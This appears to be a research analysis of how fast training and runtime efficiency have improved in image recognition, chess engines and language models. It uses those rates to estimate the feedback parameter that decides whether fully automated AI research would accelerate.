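| Hernandez and Brown, ResNet-50 level | training compute | 17 | 1.6 | 0.49 |
| Hernandez and Brown, ResNet-50 level | inference compute | 13 | 1.9 | 0.64 |
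| Erdil and Besiroglu | training compute | 9 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

If nine months is right, training efficiency in vision improved much faster than runtime efficiency. But the interval includes 15 months, so the two rates could be equal.

### Compute and energy per image

A second source on inference suggests a slower rate. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) lists the number of operations that many networks use to classify one image. GoogLeNet used 3.00 billion in 2014 for an accuracy of 69.8%, and MobileNet used 1.14 billion in 2017 for 70.6%. This 2.6-fold reduction in three years gives a halving time of about 26 months. The estimate is based on only one pair of networks, and others may have reached the same accuracy with fewer operations.

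In the same data, accuracy rose for a fixed amount of inference compute. AlexNet scored 56.5%, and in 2019 EfficientNet-B1 scored 79.1% with about as many operations. Meanwhile, the compute used by the most accurate network roughly doubled every year, from 1.42 billion operations per image for AlexNet to 1,040 billion for the leading network of 2021, which scored 90.2%.

Desislavov and colleagues also estimated energy per image by dividing each network's operations by the number that a typical chip of its release year could perform per joule. Energy use stayed almost flat across all the networks but grew exponentially for the most accurate ones. They estimated chip efficiency from manufacturers' figures rather than measuring power use, so the trends are more reliable than the individual values. They also observed that a network with similar accuracy and much lower compute usually appeared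 within a couple of years of a record-setting one; language-model prices follow the same pattern.

### How a chess engine turns compute into strength

A classical chess engine chooses a move by searching through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, until it runs out of time. It then scores the positions at the ends of these lines with an evaluation function, a formula that might include the number of pieces and the safety of the king. The engine picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well.

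The number of positions an engine must search grows exponentially with depth. If it had to examine five moves at every turn, looking one turn further ahead would take five times as much compute. Programmers can make an engine stronger on the same computer by helping it skip bad lines sooner, evaluate positions faster or judge them more accurately. All of these reduce the compute needed to play at a given strength. People wrote the evaluation function by hand and tuned it with test games, so there was no training run to make more efficient. MIRI defines algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware, which for a classical engine is the same as runtime efficiency.

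Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. To turn a rating gain into a compute saving, an analyst needs to know how many points an engine gains when its computer is twice as fast.

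### Old and new engines on equal hardware

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. About half the gain seemed to come from faster computers, though the estimates were very noisy. Grace warns that published records may overstate typical progress, because people tend to write about problems where progress is fast.

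Comparing old and new versions of the same program gives a cleaner test. According to the blog post *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, the developer of the chess engine Crafty compared his newest version with one from 15 years earlier on the same machine, and the new version was 360 points stronger. He found that doubling the computer's speed added about 80 points, so the software gain was equivalent to 4.5 doublings, or about a 23-fold increase in speed. The blog post attributes a third of Crafty's total improvement to software and the rest to hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an analysis by Adamczewski that found a similar split for chess engines generally.

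In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the programmer hippke (2020), who posts on the forum LessWrong, measured compute savings more directly. He slowed down Stockfish 8, a leading classical chess engine, until its rating fell to that of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Stockfish 8 could have played at that level on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. It needed at most two to three orders of magnitude less compute than the engines of earlier years. Over the 19 years between Deep Blue's win and Stockfish 8's release, that would be a saving of only 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year.

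Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed running this comparison in two ways, by testing a new engine on old hardware and an old engine on new hardware. The first test measures how much less compute the new engine needs to play at the old level, and the second shows how close extra compute could bring the old engine to the new level. The results can differ enormously, because each doubling of compute usually adds fewer rating points than the last.

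Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, compared Rebel 6, a strong engine from the mid-1990s, with Stockfish 13. Stockfish matched Rebel while searching 800 times fewer positions per move. Giving Rebel about 200 times more compute raised its rating by 274 points, or 36 per doubling, and left it 941 points behind Stockfish. At that rate, Rebel would need another 26 doublings to catch up, or tens of millions of times more compute. The saving over 25 years therefore averaged 1.3-fold a year at Rebel's level of play and at least twofold a year at Stockfish's. The second figure relies on a long extrapolation, and the 274 points come from comparing two rating lists that may not share a scale.

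For engines closer in age, the two tests give similar results. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Slowing Stockfish 13 until it equalled Stockfish 3 gave a factor of about 27, though from only ten games. The desktop processors that Hippke chose for the two years differed about eightfold in speed, so software improved faster than hardware over this period. All the Stockfish 3 tests used very fast games, and the factor might differ in slower ones.

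| Comparison | Compute saving | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, half of 50 points a year | converted from points | 38 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| Crafty over 15 years | 23-fold, converted from points | 40 | 1.2 | 0.21 |
| Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13, about 25 years | 800-fold | 31 | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, 8 years | 32-fold | 19 | 1.5 | 0.43 |

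The first two rows assume 80 points per doubling. The Rebel row treats every searched position as equally expensive, which is only roughly true.

The Stockfish team's records suggest faster progress. They put Stockfish 14 at least 400 points ahead of Stockfish 7, a top engine of 2016. That is a gain of about 80 points a year, equivalent to efficiency doubling every year. But matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate the difference. Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 in the team's tests, but only 379 ahead on a rating list that included many other engines. Reducing the 80 points in the same proportion gives 48 a year, or a halving time of 20 months, which is close to Hippke's result.

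### Stockfish's neural network

In August 2020 the Stockfish team began replacing its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the network on the engine's evaluations of millions of positions, each searched to a moderate depth. The network learns to estimate the evaluation a search would have produced, without running the search. Most of its inputs stay the same after a move, so the engine recalculates only part of the network, which is therefore fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

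Evaluating a position still took longer than before. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that an early version searched about half as fast as the original engine but seemed to play better. Stockfish 12 was the first full release with the network. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers) gives an estimated gain of 130 Elo points over Stockfish 11, and a 500-game match reported in the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020) showed a gain of 116. In that match, Stockfish 12 examined 76% as many positions per second but searched slightly deeper on average. Another forum member suggested that the network helps the engine find better moves early in the search, so it wastes less time on bad ones.

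A gain of 116 points is worth about 1.5 doublings of compute, or a 2.7-fold saving. Matches between versions exaggerate gains, and correcting for this reduces the saving to about 1.8-fold. Either would be several years of progress at the long-run rate for chess. The developers had to use compute once, to produce training positions and train the network, but users save compute in every game. Researchers who test engines only at play time count the whole saving as runtime progress and miss the compute used in training.

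Hippke's 32-fold saving includes this step, since Stockfish 13 uses the network and Stockfish 3 does not. Without it, the saving would be roughly 12- to 18-fold, or about 1.4-fold a year. Chess therefore has the same accounting problem as overtrained and distilled language models, but no long record of training efficiency to compare with the runtime rate.

Using a neural network also made engines depend more on their hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a much larger network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old processor. Hippke found that Leela lost strength faster than Stockfish 8 as the computer got slower, especially without a graphics chip.

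### What carries over to language models

The link between training and runtime efficiency should carry over to language models, and so should the way measured progress depends on the performance target. In vision and chess, progress looks much faster when the target is a level that old methods could barely reach. The same is true of language-model prices, so a fair comparison of training and runtime rates has to use the same target for both.

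The absolute rates are harder to transfer to language models. An image classifier can drop anything that doesn't help it sort photographs into fixed categories, but a language model has to be useful for many tasks. ImageNet also stayed the same for years, and classifying a photograph takes only one pass through the network, whereas the cost of a language task is complicated by growth in reasoning length. Chess engines are closer to reasoning models in this respect, since they play better with more time per move.

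AI companies have also spent far more on language models than anyone spent on chess engines, so a slower yearly rate in chess does not mean that each unit of research achieved less there. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates that each doubling of research effort produced about 0.8 doublings of efficiency in chess and 0.8 to 2.4 in vision. The ratio between runtime and training rates within a field is less sensitive to total effort, but it still depends on how researchers divide their time. Many vision researchers, for example, wanted networks that could run on phones, which gave them a strong reason to reduce inference compute.

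The vision rates also count only operations, so they leave out lower-precision arithmetic and faster low-level programs, as well as chip prices and profit margins. The closest equivalent for language models is the fall in compute per token that the square-root rule predicts from the training baseline, a log rate of about 0.50. This is close to the 0.55 for vision inference, but the rule is too rough for the agreement to mean much. The technical factor of 1.17 on GPQA Diamond is about twice the vision rate, but it includes savings from serving software and quantization, which the vision counts exclude.

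In one vision example, the dollar cost of training also fell much faster than the number of operations. DawnBench was a contest to train a network to ResNet-50's accuracy quickly and cheaply. According to Hernandez and Brown, entrants cut the cost 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, within a year of the contest's announcement. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold over about four years. Cheaper cloud computing, better chips and fuller use of those chips explain much of the difference, and the first entry probably cost far more than necessary even then. Because dollar and operation trends can differ this much when both describe training, a gap between them is weak evidence that runtime efficiency is improving faster than training efficiency.

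Even the training progress in vision may not be typical. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train a translation system to a fixed quality fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. They give no matching figure for inference, so we can't tell from their data whether the training and inference rates were nearly equal for a language task, as they were in vision.

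## Converting an efficiency rate into a feedback estimate

Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating depends on both the rate of efficiency gains and how quickly research effort had to grow to sustain that rate. If efficiency triples while the research workforce grows by half, AI systems that multiply along with their own efficiency would make faster and faster progress, but their progress would slow down if the same gain took ten times as many researchers. The research feedback parameter, r, measures this relationship as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

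Dividing an efficiency rate by the growth rate of research effort gives a rough estimate of r. With the efficiency rates from the earlier sections and one plausible figure for the growth of research effort, the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 4.5. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

### The equation behind r

The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual equation in 1995 to model productivity in a whole economy. *Estimating Idea Production* applies it to software:

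growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is efficiency, I is research input (such as the number of researchers) and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. The exponent λ measures how much the pace increases when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

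Suppose that efficiency and research input both grow at constant log rates, g_A and g_I. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be too. That requires the growth in research input to offset the growing difficulty exactly:

λ × g_I = β × g_A

r = λ / β = g_A / g_I

If efficiency grows at a log rate of 1.2 a year while research input grows at 0.8, r is 1.5. When growth is steady, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so this matches the definition of r in terms of doublings.

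When AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, their number grows in proportion to runtime efficiency, so I is proportional to A. Substituting A for I makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate then rises with each improvement if λ is larger than β (equivalently, if r is above 1) and falls if λ is smaller.

Eth and Davidson show this with an example. A company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The chips can then run two AI researchers, and four after the next doubling. The table shows three cases that differ only in how fast the number of papers needed for each doubling grows.

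| Efficiency doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers and months, r = 0.63 | Papers and months, r = 1 | Papers and months, r = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

The workforce doubles each time, so the next doubling comes sooner only if it needs less than twice as much work as the last one. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If that continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Real software has physical limits, so r would have to fall below 1 before then.

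Progress can be fast at first even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one. Whether progress speeds up depends only on r, but the size of the change also depends on λ. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last when λ is 1, and 79% as long when λ is 0.5.

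### The six-month compromise

Eth and Davidson use a halving time of six months for both training and running models, as a compromise between about eight months for training compute and about four for the price of running a model. They considered the training figure conservative because it leaves out post-training improvements. They considered the runtime figure aggressive because it includes changes in hardware and profit margins, though they thought software accounted for the great majority of the fall in price.

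Eth and Davidson explain in footnotes why they use the same figure for both training and running. Many improvements help the two about equally. Those that make a model smaller help training more, while distillation and quantization mainly help running, and Eth and Davidson expect these effects to roughly cancel out. They support this with nearly equal rates measured in image recognition, but have no such measurement for language models.

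Later evidence supports both adjustments but suggests they may have been too small. After adjusting for hardware and margins, the price of a given level of performance on GPQA Diamond halves about every 7.1 months. This is slower than the compromise, though the 90% interval runs from about 4 to 19 months. The newer training estimates that include post-training imply halving times of 3 to 6.6 months. If those estimates are right, training efficiency is improving faster than inference efficiency, the opposite of what Eth and Davidson started from.

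The compromise of fourfold a year may still be slow for the price record used, Appenzeller's tenfold yearly fall. Removing hardware gains of 1.43-fold leaves a sevenfold fall. Lowering that to fourfold requires assuming that shrinking markups cut prices 1.75-fold a year, or more than fivefold over the three years. This cannot be ruled out, because OpenAI's markup on GPT-3 in 2021 is not public.

The assumption of equal rates matters more for r than the choice of six months does. Most of the machine-learning evidence on r comes from training efficiency, but the loop in the table above depends on runtime efficiency. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that r above 1 for training does not directly show that the loop would accelerate. They still treat it as a rough indicator, because they expect the two rates to be similar and because a developer can also use training gains to build more capable models.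 They count a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would.

### How the choice of efficiency rate changes r

The next table divides several efficiency rates by the same growth in research input. The main column assumes a log growth rate of 0.86 a year, or 2.4-fold, which would describe a company whose research staff somewhat more than doubles every year. The last column uses 0.64, or 1.9-fold, which is the annual growth that figures in *Estimating Idea Production* imply for the number of authors publishing on deep learning for computer vision between 2012 and 2022.

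| Efficiency measure | Yearly factor | Log rate | r with input growth of 0.86 | r with input growth of 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token, Epoch AI's median | 50 | 3.91 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Training compute, MIRI's median | 16 | 2.77 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Price per token, Appenzeller | 10 | 2.30 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson's compromise | 4 | 1.39 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Price adjusted for hardware and margins | 3.22 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.83 |
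| Training compute, 8.4-month halving | 2.7 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.55 |
| Training compute at 2023 scale, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 2.1 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| The same, counting only innovations that help equally at every scale | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With research input growing at 0.86, efficiency has to improve more than 2.4-fold a year for r to exceed 1, so the choice of efficiency rate alone determines whether the calculation predicts acceleration. Epoch AI's median price trend implies very strong feedback, but it includes the effects of cheaper chips and changing margins, which automated software researchers on fixed hardware could not reproduce.

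The two rates closest to the central comparison, 3.22 and 2.7, both give values of r slightly above 1, but neither is precise enough to establish that r is above 1. The 90% interval for the adjusted price trend gives an r of 0.5 to 2.2, and the 95% interval for the training halving time gives 0.7 to 2.1. These ranges include only the error in the efficiency rates and treat the growth in research input as known exactly.

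The lowest row is based on the finding that many innovations save more compute in larger training runs. If a company's stock of chips stops growing, it can no longer gain efficiency by applying those innovations at larger scales. Counting only the innovations that help equally at every scale gives a 2.6-fold efficiency gain over 11 years, and so an r of 0.1. This is probably much too pessimistic, because a company with a large fixed stock of chips could still discover the next method that works best at large scale and benefit from it immediately, as developers did when they replaced LSTMs with transformers.

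The row above it shows that the growth rate of research input can matter just as much. The same 2.1-fold yearly gain gives an r below 1 with one input growth rate and above 1 with the other, although both are from fields that roughly doubled their research effort each year.

### Published estimates

*Estimating Idea Production* has the most detailed estimates, covering five kinds of software. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals, except for chess, where the paper gives a standard error.

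| Field | Efficiency doubling time | Central estimate of r | Range | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | not constant | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Image recognition | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

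The chess data are by far the best. The researchers had 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, which they converted into compute savings at about 99 Elo points per doubling. For research input, they used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the system Stockfish's developers use to test changes. They fitted λ and β directly, using a version of the equation that allows for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when the engine gained a neural network.

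The best-fitting values are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. Doubling the number of tests would raise the pace of progress by about 31%, while each doubling of efficiency would reduce it by about 28%. The estimate of r is a little more than one standard error below 1, so the data do not rule out a value above 1.

The chess example also shows that simple division can give too high an estimate. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its tests 23%, which gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. Division is accurate only once growing effort and growing difficulty are in balance. On the fitted values, test growth of 23% could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, so Stockfish's faster progress would have slowed eventually, but division treats it as permanent. Every value in the table of efficiency rates comes from division, so those values could also be too high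 if language-model research is still far from that balance.

For each of the other four fields, the researchers had only one average rate of progress, which they combined with the yearly number of authors publishing on the subject and broad initial assumptions about λ and β. One observation per field is not enough to test whether the equation fits, and the researchers call the results tentative. The solver figure is particularly rough because it is based on the standard two-year doubling for hardware and a published statement that algorithmic progress had at least as much impact as hardware progress.

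Chess engines, logic-puzzle solvers and linear programming have little or no training stage to improve, so their estimates describe runtime efficiency. These estimates include both the lowest and highest central values in the table, and therefore don't suggest that r is generally higher for runtime than for training.

Eth and Davidson put the most weight on image recognition and report that Epoch AI's preliminary analysis found a value as high or higher for language models. They thought post-training improvements and faster running, which multiply the gains from better training algorithms, could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess for r was roughly 1 to 4, before any reduction for fixed hardware.

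Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a lower central value of r, 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It starts from much the same evidence, then adjusts for limited experiment compute and for AI systems becoming more capable as well as more numerous. It gives a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. That figure follows almost directly from the assumed range, since r has a 58% chance of exceeding 1 if it is log-uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 3.6. The range is itself a judgement, and Forethought describes its inputs as substantially guesswork.

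Forethought also assumes that r declines steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. Starting from 1.2, r would fall to 1 after a sixth of the remaining doublings. Forethought puts the limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated researchers, or about 20 to 53 doublings. In the central case, progress would therefore accelerate for only about three to nine doublings before slowing. If r started at 3, progress would accelerate for two-thirds of the doublings.

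### What counts as research input

People in several fields make language models cheaper to run. Chip designers increase the computing speed that a dollar buys, serving engineers keep the chips busy, and model researchers find ways to get the same quality from smaller models. The number of people in each group has probably grown at a different rate. Dividing the whole fall in price by the growth in the number of model researchers wrongly credits them with the gains made by chip designers and serving engineers.

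The error could be large, because hardware also appears to have a high r. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that, historically, each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times. For graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, the estimate was about five halvings. They warn that both figures may be too high, since factories also save money through experience and larger volumes. Even a modest hardware contribution to a price trend can therefore substantially raise the apparent software r.

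A better method is to divide each group's contribution by the growth in that group's own effort. If the savings multiply, the separate values of r can then be added. Suppose model researchers improve efficiency at a log rate of 1.0 a year while their number grows at 0.8, giving an r of 1.25. Serving engineers add 0.4 while their number grows at 1.0, giving an r of 0.4. The combined r is 1.65, whereas dividing the total improvement of 1.4 by the growth in model researchers alone would give 1.75.

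This also affects Eth and Davidson's adjustment for post-training. They cite Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training improvements were worth about a threefold yearly increase in training compute, close to the 2.8-fold figure for better algorithms. Adding the two roughly doubles the efficiency rate, but it doubles r only if effort on post-training grew no faster than effort on everything else. Post-training was a young field, so its workforce may well have grown faster.

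Growth rates in young fields are especially sensitive to how the field is defined. If ten people specialise in a new kind of model one year and 100 the next, their number has grown tenfold. If the field also includes 1,000 other researchers whose number stays the same, total effort has grown only about 9%. The narrow count gives a much lower r for the same progress. It also leaves out the work behind useful ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which came from image recognition.

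For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compare median efficiency growth of 28% a year with growth of about 7% in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. Most programmers do no research on algorithms, so this broad count is a weak measure of the relevant effort. Eth and Davidson advise treating the result with particular caution.

Even a long record may not separate λ from β. *Estimating Idea Production* also examined US productivity from 1948 to 2014, but productivity and the estimated number of researchers rose together so closely that the 67 yearly values provided only about as much information for separating the two as three independent ones. The analysis could not rule out, at the usual significance level, that its measure of research effort had no effect on productivity. The chess data did rule this out, but developers and volunteers may run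 more tests when progress looks promising, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect.

### Experiment compute as an input

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so the growth in AI companies' computing power may account for some of the progress that a headcount attributes to people. Forethought combines the two inputs as follows:

research input = (labour)^α × (experiment compute)^(1 − α)

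Here α is the relative importance of labour. Suppose that α is 0.5 (an invented value), that research staff grow at a log rate of 0.86 a year, and that experiment compute grows as fast as training compute has recently, which is fourfold a year, or a log rate of 1.39. Research input then grows at a log rate of 1.12 a year. If we use the adjusted price trend of 1.17 as the efficiency rate, r falls from 1.36 to about 1.04.

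When the stock of chips stops growing, only labour can increase. Doubling labour alone raises research input by a factor of 2^α, so the relevant value for a fully automated loop is α × r, or 0.52 in this example. Counting compute as an input lowers the estimate in two ways, by reducing the progress credited to each unit of research input and by removing one source of growth in that input.

Eth and Davidson agree that holding hardware constant could reduce r significantly, but give reasons to expect a smaller reduction than such a formula implies. More efficient training reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. The objection still applies if a useful experiment has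 to be nearly as large as the best model, because developers would use their efficiency gains to run bigger experiments instead of more of them.

### Matching the years

Researchers often measure efficiency and research effort over different periods. The table of efficiency rates divides both the training baseline and the adjusted price trend by the same growth in research effort, although the baseline ends before the price trend begins. If research effort grew at 0.64 a year in the earlier period and 0.86 in the later one, the training baseline would give an r of 1.55 and the price trend would give 1.36, the reverse of their order in the table.

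Delays add to this problem. A research team may need a year or more to turn an idea into a cheaper product, so a price cut in 2025 could reflect the size of the workforce in 2023. When the workforce more than doubles every year, even a short delay greatly changes the amount of effort behind a given gain. The delay matters less for r if the workforce grows at a constant rate, since r depends only on growth rates. But AI companies probably haven't hired that regularly.

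### What experiments could settle

Staff, compute and efficiency have all risen together, so more historical data would not remove these problems. A company could separate the effects of staff and compute by giving similar research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their efficiency gains. If teams with a tenth of the compute made almost as much progress, α would be close to 1 and a fixed stock of chips would not hold automated researchers back much. Researchers could also test whether methods discovered in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. They could retrain old and new model designs on the same data to measure how much of the gains came from better algorithms rather than better text.

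These experiments would improve on paper counts and company headcounts, but testing a method at the scale of the best models costs as much as training one, which only a few companies can afford. A single round is also better suited to measuring α and λ than β, which describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. To measure β, researchers would have to follow the same kind of work through many doublings of efficiency.

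The equation may also fail when research effort changes suddenly. In the US data, research input grew about 5% a year. Forethought assumes that full automation would raise a company's research labour 900-fold at once, with 30 AI systems for each human researcher, all thinking 30 times as fast. If experiments needed no extra chips, the equation would predict 900 times faster progress with a λ of 1, and about 14 times faster with the λ fitted to chess. Forethought's central assumption is eight times faster, based on surveys of AI researchers and other rough methods. Researchers can test the effect of modest changes in staff or compute today, but they would have to extrapolate far beyond those results to estimate the effect of a 900-fold increase.

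## Judging whether faster runtime gains strengthen automated research

Automated researchers are copies of a running model, so their number depends on inference compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write that number as

number of AI researchers = A × K / c

K is the compute available for running AI researchers, c is the compute one of them needed when it was first built, and A is the gain in runtime efficiency from better algorithms since then. If the stock of chips is fixed, the workforce can grow only through A, but most forecasts take A's growth rate from studies of training. If runtime efficiency improves faster than training efficiency, these forecasts underestimate how quickly the workforce grows.

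The difference between the two rates compounds. Suppose a company's chips run 1,000 AI researchers. After two years, the same chips will run about 2,700 if compute per token falls only as fast as the square-root rule predicts from the training baseline, or about 10,400 if it falls as fast as open-weight prices have, corrected for hardware.

Serving gains also take effect sooner than training gains, because a faster low-level program helps models already in use, while a better training method helps only after a developer has trained a new model with it. But this advantage may be small. Forethought added retraining to its model by assuming that each time the speed of software progress doubles, the developer uses one doubling of efficiency to halve the length of a training run. This changed the estimated chance of ten years of AI progress happening in one year by only about two percentage points.

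### Two ceilings on research

Tadepalli examines the multiplication argument with a model in which AI research consists of many tasks. AI can do a share α of these tasks, and only people can do the rest. He calls α capability. Efficiency is the amount of work done per unit of compute on the tasks AI can do. Doing those tasks better also counts as efficiency, because the model treats one excellent worker as equivalent to several cheap, adequate ones.

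If L is the number of human researchers and X is the AI labour that the chips supply, measured in human equivalents, research capacity R cannot exceed the total labour available:

R ≤ L + X

It also cannot exceed what people could achieve if AI did all its tasks instantly and they concentrated on the others:

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The elasticity σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. When σ is 0, the extra work can't compensate at all. Tadepalli mainly uses 0.61, a value taken from an economic model of automation because nobody has estimated σ for AI research.

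If AI can do half of the tasks at a company with 100 researchers, even unlimited AI labour raises research capacity only to the equivalent of about 590 researchers, so better efficiency would not help much. If AI can do 90% of the tasks but the company's chips supply the labour of only 50 people, capacity cannot exceed 150. More capable AI would then add little, because it would only spread the same compute over more tasks.

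Progress can keep accelerating only if both ceilings rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Tadepalli calculates a return for each ceiling, equivalent to the feedback parameter r, and the smaller return determines long-run progress. The efficiency return is 1.07, which is the yearly log rate of efficiency progress (0.92) divided by the growth of research staff (0.86).

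The calculation of the capability return starts with METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a log rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that rate, or 0.88, to software. To convert longer horizons into a larger share of tasks, he fitted a curve to the lengths of the tasks in METR's test suite. On that curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, so the human share shrinks at a log rate of 1.16 a year. Dividing that rate by 1 − σ, or 0.39, and then by 0.86 gives a capability return of 3.45.

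This figure is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests. The fitted curve depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting it to all tasks longer than one hour reduces the return to about 1.4, as does keeping the original curve and setting σ to 0. Making both changes reduces it to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges based on published evidence. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, only the efficiency return was too low. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the evidence, which is poor.

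In this model, faster runtime gains strengthen the loop only until capability becomes the tighter limit. Epoch AI's median price trend, with hardware gains removed, would give an efficiency return of about 4.1. Even if the remaining price decline were all technical progress, the capability return of 3.45 would still limit the loop's strength in the long run.

### How much depends on the pooled rate

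The efficiency rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates met both conditions, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of four log rates. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the hardware-adjusted price trend for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, because it is the only one of the four that measures inference. The other half goes to the three training estimates, which cover about a decade and count operations directly.

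He concludes that training and runtime rates agree, because the adjusted price trend of 1.17 is close to the training baseline of 0.99. He says raw prices fall much faster because they also reflect hardware, pricing decisions, and training compute spent on distillation and overtraining. But the adjusted trend still includes savings from distillation, overtraining, quantization, and serving software, so the two rates may diverge when those savings run out.

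The table shows the result of replacing the pool with each source in turn. The last column is an approximate recalculation using each source's own margin of error and Tadepalli's range for staff growth.

| Source of the efficiency rate | Log rate | Efficiency return | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight prices, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1.36 | 74% |
| Pre-training of language models | 0.99 | 1.15 | 66% |
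| Image recognition | 0.92 | 1.07 | 56% |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 0.09 | 0.10 | about 0% |
| Tadepalli's pool | 0.92 | 1.07 | 56% |

Three of the sources give returns slightly above 1, and the pooled estimate is close to them only because it averages the rates arithmetically. A geometric average with the same weights would be 0.71, which implies a return of 0.83. The 0.09 estimate is probably much too low for a company with many chips, so it seems reasonable to leave it out. Splitting its weight between the other two training estimates would then give 1.24.

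The pool also leaves out the newer training estimates that include post-training, most of which would give returns of about 1.5 to 3.2. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that data on training efficiency do not necessarily understate the loop's strength.

### Copies, quality and the cost of new capabilities

A larger research workforce may be a poor substitute for a more capable one. In Tadepalli's example, a model that treats research labour as a single quantity implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's task model avoids this conclusion for research as a whole, but still allows quantity to replace quality within each task. It can also represent the gain from AI that chooses experiments better than any person only as extra efficiency.

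That gain could be large. A commenter on a forum post by the AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen suggests that the best human researchers may learn about ten times as much from each experiment as those at the 90th percentile, despite having very similar brains. The commenter infers that there is plenty of room for improvement above human level. If so, a company might gain more from a better model than from many more copies of its current one. The argument is speculative, since the tenfold figure is an impression and nobody knows how easily training could produce this skill.

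Forethought estimates that using a doubling of training efficiency to build a better model is worth about as much as two doublings of the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Using the gain instead to make an equally good model cheaper to run would yield only half a doubling to one doubling of copies. A company that wanted faster research would therefore usually choose the better model. Serving improvements do not force this choice, because they also make the better model cheaper to run.

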